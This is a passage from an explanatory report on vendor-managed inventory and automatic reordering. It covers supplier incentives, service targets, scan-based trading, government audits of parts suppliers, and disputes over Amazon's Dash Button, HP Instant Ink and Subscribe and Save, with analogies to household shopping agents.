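*Vendor-managed inventory*, a literature review by Lee, Paik and Cho (2015), found that most theoretical studies look at penalties for single events, such as stock falling below the minimum on one day. Many actual agreements instead reward or penalise the supplier for its performance over a long period. A supplier that runs out for two days in a quarter would pay a penalty under a single-event contract but might pay nothing under a long-period one. The theoretical results on the size of the gains may not carry over to long-period agreements.

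### Why the maximum matters

A maximum can protect a shop even without a penalty, if the shop can refuse anything above it. In a variation on the example of the shop with the $10 calendars, the manufacturer chooses both the quantity and the wholesale price. The shop can only accept or reject the whole deal, and it accepts if it expects to at least break even.

The manufacturer can then set a price that takes all the shop's revenue. Revenue is highest when the shop never runs out, so the manufacturer ships 100 calendars, the most that could ever sell. The shop sells 50 on average, for $500. The manufacturer charges $5 for each calendar shipped, half the retail price, so the shop makes nothing. Unlike the supplier in the earlier example, this manufacturer has no reason to ship more than 100, because the shop would pay no more in total.

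Now suppose the shop accepts no more than 60 calendars and the wholesale price stays at $5. The manufacturer ships 60, since each one still brings in $5. On average the shop sells 42, takes in $420, pays $300 and keeps $120.

| Most the shop accepts | Average number sold | Shop pays | Shop keeps | Average unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | $500 | $0 | 0 |
| 80 | 48 | $400 | $80 | 2 |
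| 60 | 42 | $300 | $120 | 8 |
| 50 | 37.5 | $250 | $125 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 32 | $200 | $120 | 18 |

If the retail price is p, the highest possible demand is 1 and the cap is q, the shop keeps p × (q − q²)/2, which is 0.12p at a cap of 0.6.

The shop keeps at least this much, because the cap also gives the manufacturer a reason to pay the shop. A shelf of 100 calendars meets all demand, but with 60, unmet demand averages eight calendars, and the manufacturer loses those sales too. It would like the shop's staff to persuade shoppers to wait for a later delivery, but it can't see how hard they try. It therefore offers the shop money for each sale saved, and offers more when the cap is lower. Without a cap, the manufacturer fills the shelf and doesn't offer this payment.

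These gains depend on the price staying at $5. If the manufacturer could raise it to $7 after the shop set a cap of 60, the shop would pay $420 and be back to making no profit. A household that limits an agent to two bottles has the same problem if the shop can raise the price per bottle.

The shop does best with a cap of 50, which is what it would order for itself at $5, because 10 × (1 − 50/100) = 5. Since the manufacturer always fills the cap, a shop that chooses the cap effectively chooses the quantity itself. The arrangement can still be worthwhile where deliveries repeat, because the supplier counts the stock and decides when to deliver.

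Industrial vending machines, which dispense gloves, tools and other supplies in factories, work this way. The supplier owns and restocks them. *Optimal Replenishment Policies for Industrial Vending Machines* (Sindermann, Gel and Erkip, 2025) studies a North American distributor with more than 100,000 of these machines. The customer pays for the goods as soon as they go into the machine. Each product has a fixed number of slots, and the supplier's best policy is to fill every slot on every visit, so it only has to decide when to visit. No penalty for overstocking is needed, because the supplier can't put in more than the slots hold.

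The distributor visited many customers daily. Sindermann and colleagues tested other schedules using data from one customer site with more than 300 products, counting the cost of visits and stockouts. The best fixed schedule cut costs by 61.7 to 78.6 percent. Deciding each visit based on the current stock of all the products together saved another 4.1 to 22.9 percent. So most of the saving came from visiting less often, which a supplier can do without live data.

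The slots limit stock, which a limit on order size would not do. Suppose a household uses one bottle of detergent a month and lets its agent buy up to two bottles per order. An agent that orders every week could buy 104 bottles in a year without breaking the rule. If the limit were two bottles in the cupboard, the agent could not order more once there were two, until someone opened one.

### What these safeguards need

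A customer needs bargaining power to get stock limits into the contract. In Lee and Cho's model, the retailer writes the terms and the supplier can only accept or refuse, but a small shop that buys from a dominant manufacturer may have to accept whatever range the manufacturer offers. Verheijen notes that a dominant firm can force decisions on its partner and still demand most of the savings.

A more powerful supplier can benefit the two firms as a whole. Verheijen describes two models by Bichescu and Fry. In one, the customer sets the re-order point and the supplier sets the size of each shipment, and total costs are lowest when the supplier is the more powerful firm. In the other, a powerful supplier chooses how often to deliver, and joint profits come close to the best possible, but service gets worse. A household can't write terms for a large online shop, but it can choose between agents,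 so it can most easily get a limit when the firm running the agent offers one to attract users.

Setting the limits also requires a reasonable estimate of demand, which changes when, say, a teenager leaves home. A maximum stated in months of use adjusts to such changes only if someone measures use, and an online shop usually has data only on purchases. If a family buys six bottles in three months because of a discount but uses only three, the shop's agent may conclude that the family uses two a month. A limit of two months' supply then allows four bottles instead of two, so buying too much in the past raises the limit on future stock.

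Sometimes the customer knows its demand but has reasons not to tell the supplier. *A Mechanism Design Approach to Vendor Managed Inventory* proposes that the supplier first learn from several periods of sales data, then decide when to screen the retailer, which means offering it terms that lead it to reveal how much it expects to sell. The supplier's stock decisions both satisfy shoppers and help it learn about the market. In the model, this approach significantly improved the supplier's expected profit and made the whole supply chain more efficient. A household might similarly not want to tell a shop about a new baby or a planned move, even if doing so would improve its deliveries.

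A penalty works only if someone notices the breach and collects the money. A supermarket that counts its stock daily can deduct $7.50 from the supplier's next invoice. A family would have to count its bottles, work out the penalty and persuade the shop to pay, for only a few dollars, so in practice the penalty would be zero. Limits that block an order before it goes through, or physical limits like the slots in a vending machine, suit households better. Save Mart's approval doesn't need a penalty because the buyer can change an order before the goods leave.

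### When the customer controls the supplier's stock

Some customers decide how much stock their suppliers keep, which Chen, Cohen and Lee (2024) call customer-managed inventory in *Enhancing Customer–Supplier Coordination Through Customer-Managed Inventory*. They found that this arrangement also needs the right incentives, in particular cost sharing and a negotiated wholesale price, because the customer chooses the quantity while the supplier pays to keep it, the reverse of plain VMI.

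Suppose a printer maker tells its supplier each week how many circuit boards to have ready. It may need any number from 0 to 100. Each unused board costs the supplier $3 to keep for the week, and each missing board costs the printer maker $9 in delayed printers. If the printer maker pays none of the holding cost, it asks for 100 boards. On average 50 go unused, which costs the supplier $150 a week.

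The best number of boards for the two firms together is 75, because the chance of having enough should be 9/(9 + 3), or 75 percent. Unused boards then cost about $84 a week and missing ones about $28, for a total of about $112. The printer maker would choose 75 itself if it paid the $3 for each unused board. But its weekly cost would then rise from nothing to about $112, so it would reject the change unless the supplier lowered its prices. The supplier would save $150 a week, so a price cut worth $130 a week would leave both firms better off.

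Calculating the right quantity is harder in practice because a shortage at the supplier also changes how much stock the customer needs. Chen and colleagues split the problem into two newsvendor calculations, one for each firm, with extra cost terms for the effect of the supplier's shortages. The results were close to the best possible.

They applied this to Hewlett Packard's network printer division and found that well-designed contracts could reduce total stock-related costs. Chen and colleagues conclude that customer control suits suppliers with long lead times and high holding costs. A supplier with a long lead time has to commit itself well before it sees the customer's order, when the customer may already have a better idea of what it will need.

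## Bakery deliveries, service targets and silo sensors: what a customer can monitor

Save Mart can hold its suppliers to an agreed stock level because it has daily warehouse figures and a buyer to read them. Many other customers rely on a service target, such as a stockout rate of no more than 5 percent, because it is easy to measure. But a supplier can meet the target and still leave the customer unable to serve its own buyers.

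### Five stockouts, fifty late days

Choi, Dai and Song (2004), in *On Measuring Supplier Performance Under Vendor-Managed-Inventory Programs in Capacitated Supply Chains*, studied a manufacturer that builds to order from parts a supplier stocks at or near the factory. Managers in contract electronics manufacturing wanted to know what service level to demand from suppliers to keep promises to their own customers. Choi and colleagues showed that the usual rule of thumb, demanding at least the level promised to customers, isn't enough.

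Suppose a factory gets orders for 10 printers a day and can build 11. Each printer needs one circuit board, and the supplier runs short of boards on five days out of 100. If it is one board short each time, the factory finishes the missing printer the next day, so it ends five days with a late order. If the supplier has no boards on those five days, the factory falls 10 printers behind each time and can make up only one a day. It then ends 50 days with late orders, 10 for each stockout, even though the stockout rate is still 5 percent.

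A factory that can build 15 printers a day catches up much faster:

| Boards missing over 100 days | Stockout rate | Average boards short per day | Late days if the factory can build 11 | Late days if it can build 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 board on each of 5 days | 5% | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 boards on each of 5 days | 5% | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 board on each of 50 days | 50% | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |

The fill rate isn't enough by itself either. A supplier that is 50 boards short over 100 days has a fill rate of about 95 percent, whether it misses 10 boards at a time or one. But the factory that can build 15 printers a day has late orders on 10 days in the first case and on 50 days in the second.

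Choi and colleagues calculated how often a manufacturer has late orders when its supplier's production fails at random. They varied how often production failed, how much spare capacity the supplier had and how many parts it kept in stock, while holding the supplier's stockout rate close to 5 percent. The manufacturer had late orders between 6 and 34 percent of the time.

Choi and colleagues compare two suppliers that met the same target for how often they ran out of stock, with a factory that could build 11 units a day. The first supplier produced on 95 percent of days and kept up to 19 parts in stock, and the factory had late orders on 13 percent of days. The second produced on only 80 percent of days and met the target by keeping up to 55 parts, but the factory had late orders on 32 percent of days. The figures imply that the second supplier was short by about 6.5 parts in an average stockout,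 compared with about 2.7 for the first.

A minimum stock level, as in a minimum-maximum contract, doesn't solve this problem. Choi and colleagues found that the manufacturer's service could vary even if the supplier had to keep enough parts for a full day of maximum output.

### A contract on two numbers

Their remedy is to put two numbers in the contract, the supplier's stockout rate and its expected backorders, meaning the average number of parts short per day. They derived a formula that estimates how often the manufacturer will have late orders. For a factory that receives an average of 20 orders a day, varying at random, and can build 30, it is roughly

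late share = 0.970 × stockout rate + 0.0984 × average parts short + 0.0164.

The last term covers days when orders exceed what the factory can build, which no supplier can prevent. If the factory wants late orders on no more than 5 percent of days, it can offer the supplier this menu:

| Stockout rate | Average parts short per day | What this allows in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.242 | 10 stockouts of about 24 parts |
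| 2% | 0.144 | 20 stockouts of about 7 parts |
| 3% | 0.045 | 30 stockouts of about 1.5 parts |

The supplier can choose whichever row is cheapest for it. The factory needs to know only its own demand and capacity and the number of parts missing each day, not the supplier's costs or how the supplier runs its plant. In simulations of 108 different settings, the formula overstated the share of late days in all but two. It was accurate when that share was below 10 percent, the range most manufacturers would aim for. Because the formula is an estimate, a manufacturer that needs a firm guarantee would have to use a stricter one, which Choi and colleagues also provide.

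They point out that the problem doesn't arise in a shop, because shoppers take goods straight from the shelf that the supplier fills, so the supplier's stockout rate is also the shop's. A household is more like the factory. If it runs out of detergent on 18 separate days in a year, it puts off the washing by a day each time. If it runs out for 18 days in a row, the washing piles up and the machine can do only a limited number of loads a day. The stockout rate is about 5 percent either way, so a family would do better to limit how long it can go without detergent.

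### Bread that belongs to the bakery

Factory staff notice a missing part because a printer needs it, but it is harder to tell what happened to a loaf that disappears between the delivery van and the till. The contract determines who pays for the loaf. In scan-based trading, the form of VMI that Walmart uses, the supplier owns the goods until the till scans them. The shop no longer needs to check deliveries at the door, but it has less reason to prevent shrinkage, the loss of stock through theft, damage, spoilage or misplacement.

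Min Choi's doctoral thesis at Arizona State University, *Moral Hazard, Power, and Risk Sharing in Scan-Based Trading* (2016), measured the effect with data from a large American bakery company. Choi took up the subject after interviewing an operations manager at Shamrock Foods, a regional dairy supplier. The manager said the company was losing 9 percent of its stock in shops under scan-based trading when it should have been losing about 2 percent, but he had no data to prove it.

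The bakery supplied four supermarket chains in the north-eastern United States, two under ordinary VMI and two under scan-based trading. It planned deliveries and restocked the shelves under both contracts, and the shops kept no bread in back rooms. Choi followed 96 products in 36 stores for 168 days in 2015, which gave 53,760 daily observations.

The records showed how many stale or damaged items the bakery had credited to each shop. They didn't show how many had been stolen or misplaced, because nobody counted the shelves every day, so Choi estimated that number from deliveries and sales. Suppose a shop receives 20 loaves on Monday, sells eight and has none go stale, which leaves 12. The bread keeps for seven days. If the shop sells nine more loaves than it receives over the next six days, those nine presumably came from Monday's 12, and Choi would count the other three as lost.

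Comparing the chains directly could mislead, because a chain that manages its stock badly might prefer a contract that leaves the losses to the supplier. Choi therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects which contract a chain chooses but affects shrinkage only through that choice. The instrument was the number of postcode areas where the chain had stores. Choi reasoned that smaller chains were more likely to choose scan-based trading because they needed to save money to expand.

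By this estimate, scan-based trading added 0.92 stale or damaged items and 0.70 missing items per product per store each day. The total of 1.62 items equals about 4.4 percent of a product's average shelf space. It is a large difference, since the average product lost 3.4 items a day across all the stores. Choi put the cost at $27.40 per product per store per week, valuing every lost item at the average price of $2.41. This overstates the bakery's loss if some of the stale bread would never have sold.

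The effect had the same direction in nine other versions of the model. But the study covered only four chains, two on scan-based trading and two on VMI, so any other difference between the pairs could explain part of the result. The instrument is also questionable, because a chain with more stores may have better stock control, which would reduce shrinkage directly.

The bakery also appears to have paid for stale and damaged goods under both contracts, while scan-based trading mainly changed who paid for missing items. Shops caring less about losses they no longer pay for would therefore explain the extra missing items better than the extra stale ones, although a shop that neglects a shelf may well end up with more of both.

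Shops also had 0.18 more stale or damaged items and 0.41 more missing items a day when an outside delivery firm restocked the shelves than when the bakery's own staff did. The bakery had handed part of its job to the firm and had little way to see how well the drivers did it.

Consignment therefore gives the customer less reason to take care of the goods, as generous return rights did with Bausch & Lomb's distributors. Choi suggests that suppliers pay an outside firm to check on shops, or make shops pay for shrinkage above the industry average. Suppose the average shop loses two loaves in every 100 and one shop loses five. The bakery would pay for two of the five and the shop for three, which would give the shop a reason to look after the bread. Both remedies need a reliable count of missing loaves, which is harder to get when shops using scan-based trading stop checking deliveries.

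If a shop owned the detergent in a family's cupboard and charged for each wash, the family would also have less reason to mop up a leak or put the cap back on. The shop would probably raise its price per wash to cover the waste, so careful families would pay more because of careless ones.

### Silos that report their own level

Counting is much easier in the chemical industry, where customers keep raw materials in silos. General Electric offered a web service called Global Vendor Managed Inventory to chemical and plastics companies. Electronic sensors measured the material in each silo, and the customer's buyers and the supplier's order staff saw the same figures. They could also see how fast the customer was using the material, how much it expected to use and which shipments were on the way.

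The service could alert users when stock went above a set level. Suppose a factory has 40 tonnes of plastic pellets in a silo, with the alert set at 60, and the supplier delivers 25 more. The customer learns of the excess that day, without sending anyone to look. The alert gives the customer evidence that the supplier can't easily dispute, though it doesn't stop the delivery, as the fixed number of slots in a vending machine would.

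Eighty-nine users of the service, both customers and suppliers, answered a questionnaire. Sixty percent used only the service's figures to make replenishment decisions, and 69 percent said that relations with their supplier or customer had improved. Lack of trust was not a major problem, though it worried suppliers more than customers. Almost all had used the service for at least six months, so the answers leave out firms that gave it up early. There was also no comparison with firms that had no sensors.

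Only 28 percent had connected the figures to their own business systems. The rest, if they compared the silo readings with their orders and invoices at all, would have had to do so some other way. A sensor can show that 25 tonnes arrived, but not whether the price was right or the customer needed a delivery that week.

Sensors suit a silo because it holds one material, which people are unlikely to carry away. A family's cupboard holds many products from different shops, and some may be in the bathroom or at a neighbour's house. At home, a sensor would work best for something that stays in one place and runs down steadily, such as detergent in a washing machine's tank.

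### When managers change the order

Once a customer can see its stock, it has to decide when to overrule the system that orders for it. The best evidence comes from retailers whose own software recommends the orders, because no supplier is involved that would gain from selling more. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2007) used data on 19,417 product-store combinations from five shops in a supermarket chain. It found that store managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones.

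Suppose the software recommends ordering a case of detergent on Saturday, but the manager orders it on Thursday, when staff have time to unpack it. The case sits in the shop for two extra days, which the software would count as waste, but the shop saves labour at the weekend and is less likely to run out. The software left out both the cost of handling goods in the shop and the extra sales from fuller shelves. Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers' changes added value.

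The researchers then wrote a procedure that adjusted the software's recommendations the way the managers did. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, while keeping about the same number of days of stock. So the managers knew something useful, but software could apply it more consistently once the researchers had identified it.

Overrides can also do harm. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, a car-parts retailer let its merchants override an automated decision tool, and the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. Merchants did better than the tool with products whose sales were still growing and worse with mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that the software has little sales history for a new part, while a merchant may know why demand is rising.

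A later experiment at a spare-parts chain instead let merchants change the forecast that the inventory algorithm used to calculate stock. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that this raised profitability by an average of 4.92 percent compared with full automation. More accurate forecasts didn't always mean higher profits, so a retailer that evaluated its merchants by forecast accuracy alone could misjudge them.

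The two experiments may differ in other ways, but they suggest that people do better when they supply information than when they replace the system's answer. A user could tell the agent that six guests are coming next week and let it work out how much more yoghurt to buy. If the user only changed the order from four pots to 20, the agent would have no indication that the increase was temporary and might order 20 again. This assumes that the agent works for the user. If it works for the seller, the user also needs to be able to reject the order, because telling a shop about the guests gives it a reason to send too much.

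### Audits of screws and car parts

Most contracts between firms are private, but governments sometimes publish audits of suppliers that run their storerooms. In 1998 the US Defense Department hired Raytheon to keep the bins of screws, bolts and rivets full at a naval aircraft repair depot in Cherry Point, North Carolina. Raytheon was responsible for ordering, stocking and billing. The department's Inspector General reported in *Industrial Prime Vendor Program at the Naval Aviation Depot* (2001) that Raytheon managed the bins effectively and that parts were more readily available than before.

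The auditors calculated that Raytheon had overcharged the depot by $666,883 when total sales under the contract had reached only $1.57 million. They blamed items without an agreed price, mistakes in the unit of issue and weak oversight of the contract. A unit-of-issue mistake can greatly inflate a bill. If rivets cost $5 per hundred and the supplier charges $5 each, the customer pays $500 for 100 rivets instead of $5. Raytheon refunded $337,893 in June 2000, about half the overcharge.

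The depot's mechanics had no reason to complain, since the bins were full. A service target wouldn't have revealed the overcharge either, because it doesn't cover prices. Raytheon was also supposed to buy parts more cheaply than the government could, but 82 percent of the material by value still came from the government's own supply system. About a third of the material on the contract clearly exceeded the agreed cost goals.

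New York City had a contract that set service targets, but the city department in charge did not properly check them. In 2013 the city hired Genuine Parts Company, which owns the NAPA car-parts business, to run storerooms for six city agencies. Within ten minutes of a request, the company had to deliver every part that the city used weekly, 90 percent of those used between every two weeks and every quarter, and 80 percent of those used less often.

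The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Oversight of the Department of Citywide Administrative Services* (2017) found that deliveries consistently fell short and that the department didn't make sure parts were in the right category. If a part that mechanics need every week is listed as one they need twice a year, the supplier can miss one request in five and still meet its target. The department also had little evidence that it had checked the supplier's invoices, and it had let the supplier see the sanitation department's own stock. It generally accepted the recommendations but disputed several findings.

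A customer that relies on its supplier to measure performance has a similar problem. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) found that the department had not ensured that its main medical supplier reported its fill rate correctly. This was not VMI, because the hospitals placed the orders themselves, but a VMI supplier could also misreport its results.

Houston sued the same car-parts company after an internal audit found more than $1 million in overcharges, according to Government Fleet's *Houston Sues Parts Supplier for $1M Overage* (2016). The overcharges included $299,421 in management fees that the company had calculated as a percentage of sales instead of from its basic operating costs. A percentage fee gives a supplier that also decides the orders another reason to sell more. The company said that the city was misreading the contract and that it had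 saved the city money.

In Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a supplier that managed the town's parts stock billed it at least $210,035 for parts that didn't match the repair jobs, according to Government Fleet. The state auditor could find the mismatch because the town created a work order for every repair, which gave it a record besides the supplier's account of the parts used.

The chemical companies had a count that both sides could accept because a sensor produced it, and a scale under the detergent could give a family and a shop the same kind of count. Choi and colleagues' menu makes it hard for a supplier to meet its target on paper while failing the customer. Finding time to check is harder. The government audits took trained staff, who had large sums to recover, whereas a family overcharged by 50 cents on each of 12 bottles a year loses only $6. A shop that overcharges a million families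 this way collects $6 million a year.

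## Amazon's Dash Button and HP's ink subscription: automatic reordering for households

Years before AI agents could shop, households let sellers reorder for them by fixed rules, such as one bottle every two months. Most of the resulting disputes were about subscriptions that people had not meant to start or keep, or about prices that changed from one order to the next. Few were about sellers deliberately sending too much, as Bausch & Lomb did, because the household set the quantity in most of these schemes.

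| Scheme | What triggers a delivery | What the household pays | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash Button | Someone presses a button | The price on the day | No price visible before the order |
| Dash Replenishment | An appliance runs low on supplies | The price on the day | Shared some of the button's contract terms |
| HP Instant Ink | The printer reports that ink is low | A monthly fee for a number of pages | Cartridges that stop working, higher fees |
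| Subscribe and Save | A date arrives | The price on the day, less a discount | Price rises, sign-ups by mistake |

### A button with no price on it

The Dash Button was a small plastic device that carried one brand's name and could hang next to a washing machine. Amazon introduced it in 2015 and brought it to Germany in 2016. The customer used Amazon's shopping app to connect the button to the home Wi-Fi and choose one of that brand's products, whose price and quantity the app showed. After that, each press ordered the product, even with the phone off. According to the law firm svlaw, the customer had 15 minutes to cancel free of charge in the app.

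With the Dash Button, the household decided when to reorder, as a shop does under retailer-managed inventory, but Amazon controlled the price and, to some extent, the product. Suppose a customer sets up the button in January to order a 1.5-litre bottle of detergent at €9. If the price has risen to €11 by June, the customer finds out only after pressing the button. If the bottle is out of stock, Amazon may send a 1.2-litre bottle of the same brand. At €9, the smaller bottle raises the price per litre from €6 to €7.50.

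The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia (Verbraucherzentrale NRW) sued Amazon over the Dash Button, and a Munich court ruled in the association's favour in March 2018. According to its press release, *Amazons Dash Button bricht Gesetze auf Knopfdruck* (2018), Amazon sent the price and product details to the app only after the customer had pressed the button.

The Munich Higher Regional Court upheld the judgment on 10 January 2019, for reasons summarized in the headnotes to OLG München's *Unzulässigkeit des Angebots eines "Dash Buttons" für Bestellungen bei Amazon* (2019). German law requires an order button to carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear, and the Dash Button did not. The seller must also give the product's main features and total price immediately before the customer orders. Amazon had given them at set-up, which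 could be months earlier.

The court also struck out two contract terms because they were unclear. One allowed the price, taxes, delivery cost, availability and seller to change between orders. The other allowed Amazon to replace an unavailable product with a suitable one of the same type and brand, for example in a slightly different size. The term the court quoted did not allow a change of brand, although Shah reported in Entrepreneur that Amazon could make one.

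Amazon called the ruling "hostile to innovation" and argued that customers should decide for themselves whether the button was convenient. It had a point. Customers liked the button because it had no screen, and anyone who disliked the price could cancel within 15 minutes. But that window protected only customers who opened the app after every press, and they could just as easily have ordered in the app.

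The court did not allow a further appeal. Becker's *Verbot von Amazon Dash-Button* (2019) reported that Amazon planned to challenge that decision, but the Federal Court of Justice dismissed its complaint as inadmissible in October 2020. Amazon had already stopped selling the button within two months of the Munich ruling, telling Retail Dive (2019) that existing buttons would keep working. It stopped accepting orders from them worldwide on 31 August 2019 (Engadget, *Amazon will disconnect Dash Buttons on August 31st*, 2019) and pointed customers to its other reordering services.

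The ruling probably wasn't the main reason Amazon stopped selling the button. It applied only in Germany, and few people used the button anywhere. Fortune (2019) gives an earlier figure of nearly 6,000 button orders a day, or about one every 14 seconds, while Amazon handled hundreds of orders a second at peak times. Chain Store Age's *Amazon shuts off sales of Dash buttons* attributes the decision to the growth of voice shopping and of appliances that reorder by themselves.

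Voice shopping had the same legal problem. The Austrian consumer association VKI sued Amazon over both the button and Alexa, its voice assistant. The Vienna Commercial Court found that neither gave customers enough information before an order or made them confirm that they would have to pay. Amazon withdrew its appeal on these points, having already improved Alexa's ordering process during the case, according to VKI's *Bestellmodus bei Amazons „Alexa“ und „Dash-Button“ nicht gesetzeskonform* (2021). VKI also challenged Alexa's terms of use, but that claim failed because VKI had sued Amazon EU, and Austria's Supreme Court held that a sister company, Amazon Media EU, used those terms. A household with a complaint about a reordering device may therefore first have to work out which company it has a contract with.

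Dash Replenishment lets an appliance, such as a printer or washing machine, reorder supplies when they run low. It is closer to vendor-managed inventory than the button was, because a stock reading triggers the order. But the reading covers only the machine, so a washing machine that counts loads may order detergent even though someone has just brought a bottle home from the supermarket.

The price-change term that the Munich court struck out covered any device that worked with the service, not only the button. Showing the price immediately before the order is harder when an appliance places the order itself. One solution would be a mandate with a maximum price, above which the appliance needs the user's approval.

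### Paying by the page

HP's Instant Ink, which started in 2013, avoids the problem by not charging for deliveries. The printer reports its ink level to HP over the internet, and HP posts a new cartridge before the old one runs out. The household pays a monthly fee for a set number of pages, and a page with a single line of text counts the same as a full-page photograph.

HP's ink subscription is economically close to VMI with consignment. HP decides when to ship and earns nothing extra for unused ink. Suppose a 100-page plan costs $6 a month, and a cartridge costs HP $4 to make and mail. If HP sold cartridges for $30 each, sending five would bring in $150. Under the subscription, sending five costs HP $20, and it still receives $6 a month.

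A supplier that owns the unsold goods may send too little, as in the calendar example. HP is less likely to do this because it knows how much ink is left and can estimate when it will run out. If a printer runs dry, HP keeps collecting the fee for a while but risks losing the customer.

HP can still gain when a household chooses too large a plan, because the household pays for pages it never prints even though it doesn't accumulate spare ink. A household that prints 20 pages a month on the 100-page plan pays 30 cents a page, instead of the 6 cents it would pay if it printed all 100. HP lets customers carry some unused pages over to later months, which helps a household whose printing varies from month to month but not one that always prints little.

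Unlike an ordinary ink seller, HP bears the cost of the extra ink that photographs use. Subscribers therefore have no reason to print photographs sparingly, just as shops under scan-based trading had less reason to look after the bakery's bread. HP has to recover that cost through its fees, so people who print mostly text pay for some of the ink in other subscribers' photographs.

The disputes have been over what happens when the payments stop. When a customer cancels, the subscription cartridges stop working at the end of the billing period, even if half full. This is consistent with consignment, since the customer paid for pages and not for ink. But a supplier has to collect its goods from a supermarket, whereas HP can disable a cartridge remotely. In *My Printer Is Extorting Me* (2023), Atlantic journalist Charlie Warzel described how HP disabled his printer because the credit card he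 used for the subscription had expired.

HP has also been criticised over fees. It originally offered 15 pages a month for free, then told those customers in 2020 that they would have to pay 99 cents. Cory Doctorow criticised the change in *Ink-Stained Wretches* (2020), an essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, because HP had promised free ink for life. Consignment doesn't stop a supplier from raising its price once the customer depends on the service. A customer who leaves over a $1 rise has to buy a $30 cartridge before printing another page.

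### Coffee every two months

Amazon's Subscribe and Save sends a product at an interval the customer chooses, at a discount of up to 15 percent. Amazon has no information about how much of the product the customer has left. Suppose a family subscribes to one bottle of detergent a month, and then a teenager leaves home and each bottle lasts two months. A year later, the family has six bottles it didn't need. Amazon made six extra sales without choosing to overstock the family, and it had little reason to ask whether they still needed a bottle every month.

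The price of an Amazon subscription can change between deliveries. On 15 May 2026 Aaron and Leah Herman, a Pittsburgh couple, sued Amazon in a federal court in Seattle on behalf of all American subscribers. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed by Stritmatter Law, one of their law firms, cites terms that let Amazon change a subscription's price at any time and for any reason. The discount applies to the product's price on the day.

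The Hermans subscribed to Lavazza ground coffee every two months. The complaint gives these prices:

| Order | Price before discount | Price after 15 percent discount |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2024 | $19.53 | $16.60 |
| 11 April 2024 | $20.05 | $17.04 |
| 26 July 2024 | $25.00 | $21.25 |
| 20 October 2024 | $33.75 | $28.69 |

A price rise of about 18 percent cancels a 15 percent discount. By July the Hermans were paying more with the discount than the full February price. Their last three orders cost about $17 more in total than they would have at the February price. Few people would sue over $17, so the couple want to represent a whole class of subscribers.

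Amazon emailed them about the October price at 8:54 p.m. on the last day they could change the order. The coffee cost $28.69, and that same day they bought it from another seller on Amazon for $25.90. This supports their claim that the subscription price was not the best available, but it also suggests that they could find a better one in an evening. According to the trade newsletter Shopifreaks (2026), Amazon told reporters that it emails subscribers any price changes before each order and that they can skip or cancel at any time.

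The complaint alleges that Amazon deliberately sets a low price to attract subscribers and then raises it, but it offers less evidence for this than for the price increases themselves. In one example, Amazon charged $14.96 for Maxwell House coffee, or $14.21 with a subscription, while 18 offers from other sellers ranged from $16.99 to $29.90. This shows that Amazon's price was low at one moment, but not that Amazon planned to raise it. Wholesale coffee prices also rose sharply in 2024, which may explain part of what the Hermans paid.

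A more serious allegation is that existing subscribers often pay more than someone who subscribes to the same product from the same seller that day. If so, they could save money by cancelling and signing up again. Rising costs cannot explain a price gap on the same day. An agent that reorders without comparing prices would leave a household open to the same treatment. These remain allegations, and the one family's orders don't show how common such gaps are.

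### A subscription by default

Some Subscribe and Save customers never meant to subscribe. In April 2024 Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, fined two Amazon companies €10 million, the legal maximum, because Amazon's Italian site had pre-selected a recurring purchase instead of a single one for a range of products. A customer who clicked through the order without changing that selection would receive the product repeatedly.

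The decision, AGCM (2024), describes how Amazon chose those products. Until May 2023, Amazon pre-selected the subscription when subscribing would save the customer money. After that, it also considered delivery speed, product type, whether the customer had subscribed before and how likely the customer was to buy the product again. Amazon therefore used a forecast of demand to help decide which customers saw a subscription as the default.

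Amazon gave the authority figures for 2023, some of which the published decision shows only as ranges:

| | January to June 2023 | July to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with the subscription pre-selected | 1 to 5 million | 1 to 5 million |
| Customers who deselected it | 50 to 80% | 30 to 60% |
| Customers who cancelled after the first purchase and said they had subscribed by mistake | 10,000 to 50,000 | 10,000 to 50,000 |
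| Requests for help from customer service | 3,789 | 1,815 |

Amazon argued that these figures showed customers were in control, because many deselected the subscription, few complained, and the cancellation rate was about the same whether the subscription or the single purchase was pre-selected. The decision puts both cancellation rates between 1 and 5 percent, so they could still differ substantially. Amazon also pointed to the savings of up to 15 percent and to the emails it sends before each delivery, which let customers cancel without a penalty.

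The authority replied that only people who had noticed the subscription cancelled it, and that they were probably a small part of the total. It also rejected the emails as a remedy, because they arrived after the customer had subscribed, and the customer still had to act to cancel. The final button at checkout read only "buy now", with the subscription terms in less prominent text below it. In its English summary, AGCM said that customers might buy periodically "even when there is no actual need". A recurring order also keeps the household from buying elsewhere, which benefits Amazon whether it sells the product itself or takes a commission from another seller.

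Amazon appealed, and in February 2025 an administrative court in Rome cut the fine to €5 million, according to Clifford Chance's *Italian Competition Newsletter* (2025). The court held that the default was not an aggressive practice, because customers could always change it before they paid. But it found the page misleading, because its design could lead people to complete a purchase without noticing the pre-selected option. Sellers that run other reordering schemes may therefore be able to set a default that favours them, as long as customers are likely to notice it.

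### What sellers earn from people who forget

A person who subscribed on purpose may also stop wanting the product but keep paying. How often this happens is hard to measure because a seller's records look the same whether a subscriber is satisfied or has forgotten the subscription. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) distinguishes these cases using data from a large payment card network on ten subscription services.

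When a bank replaces a card, for example because it has expired, any subscription charged to it lapses unless the subscriber renews it. Suppose 100 people subscribe to a monthly service and 40 of them no longer want it. In an ordinary month, perhaps four of the 40 cancel. If all 100 cards expire at once, the 60 who want the service enter their new card details and the other 40 do nothing, so the service loses 40 subscribers instead of four. A card's expiry date has little to do with how much its owner likes the service, so the extra cancellations show roughly how many people were paying for something they no longer wanted.

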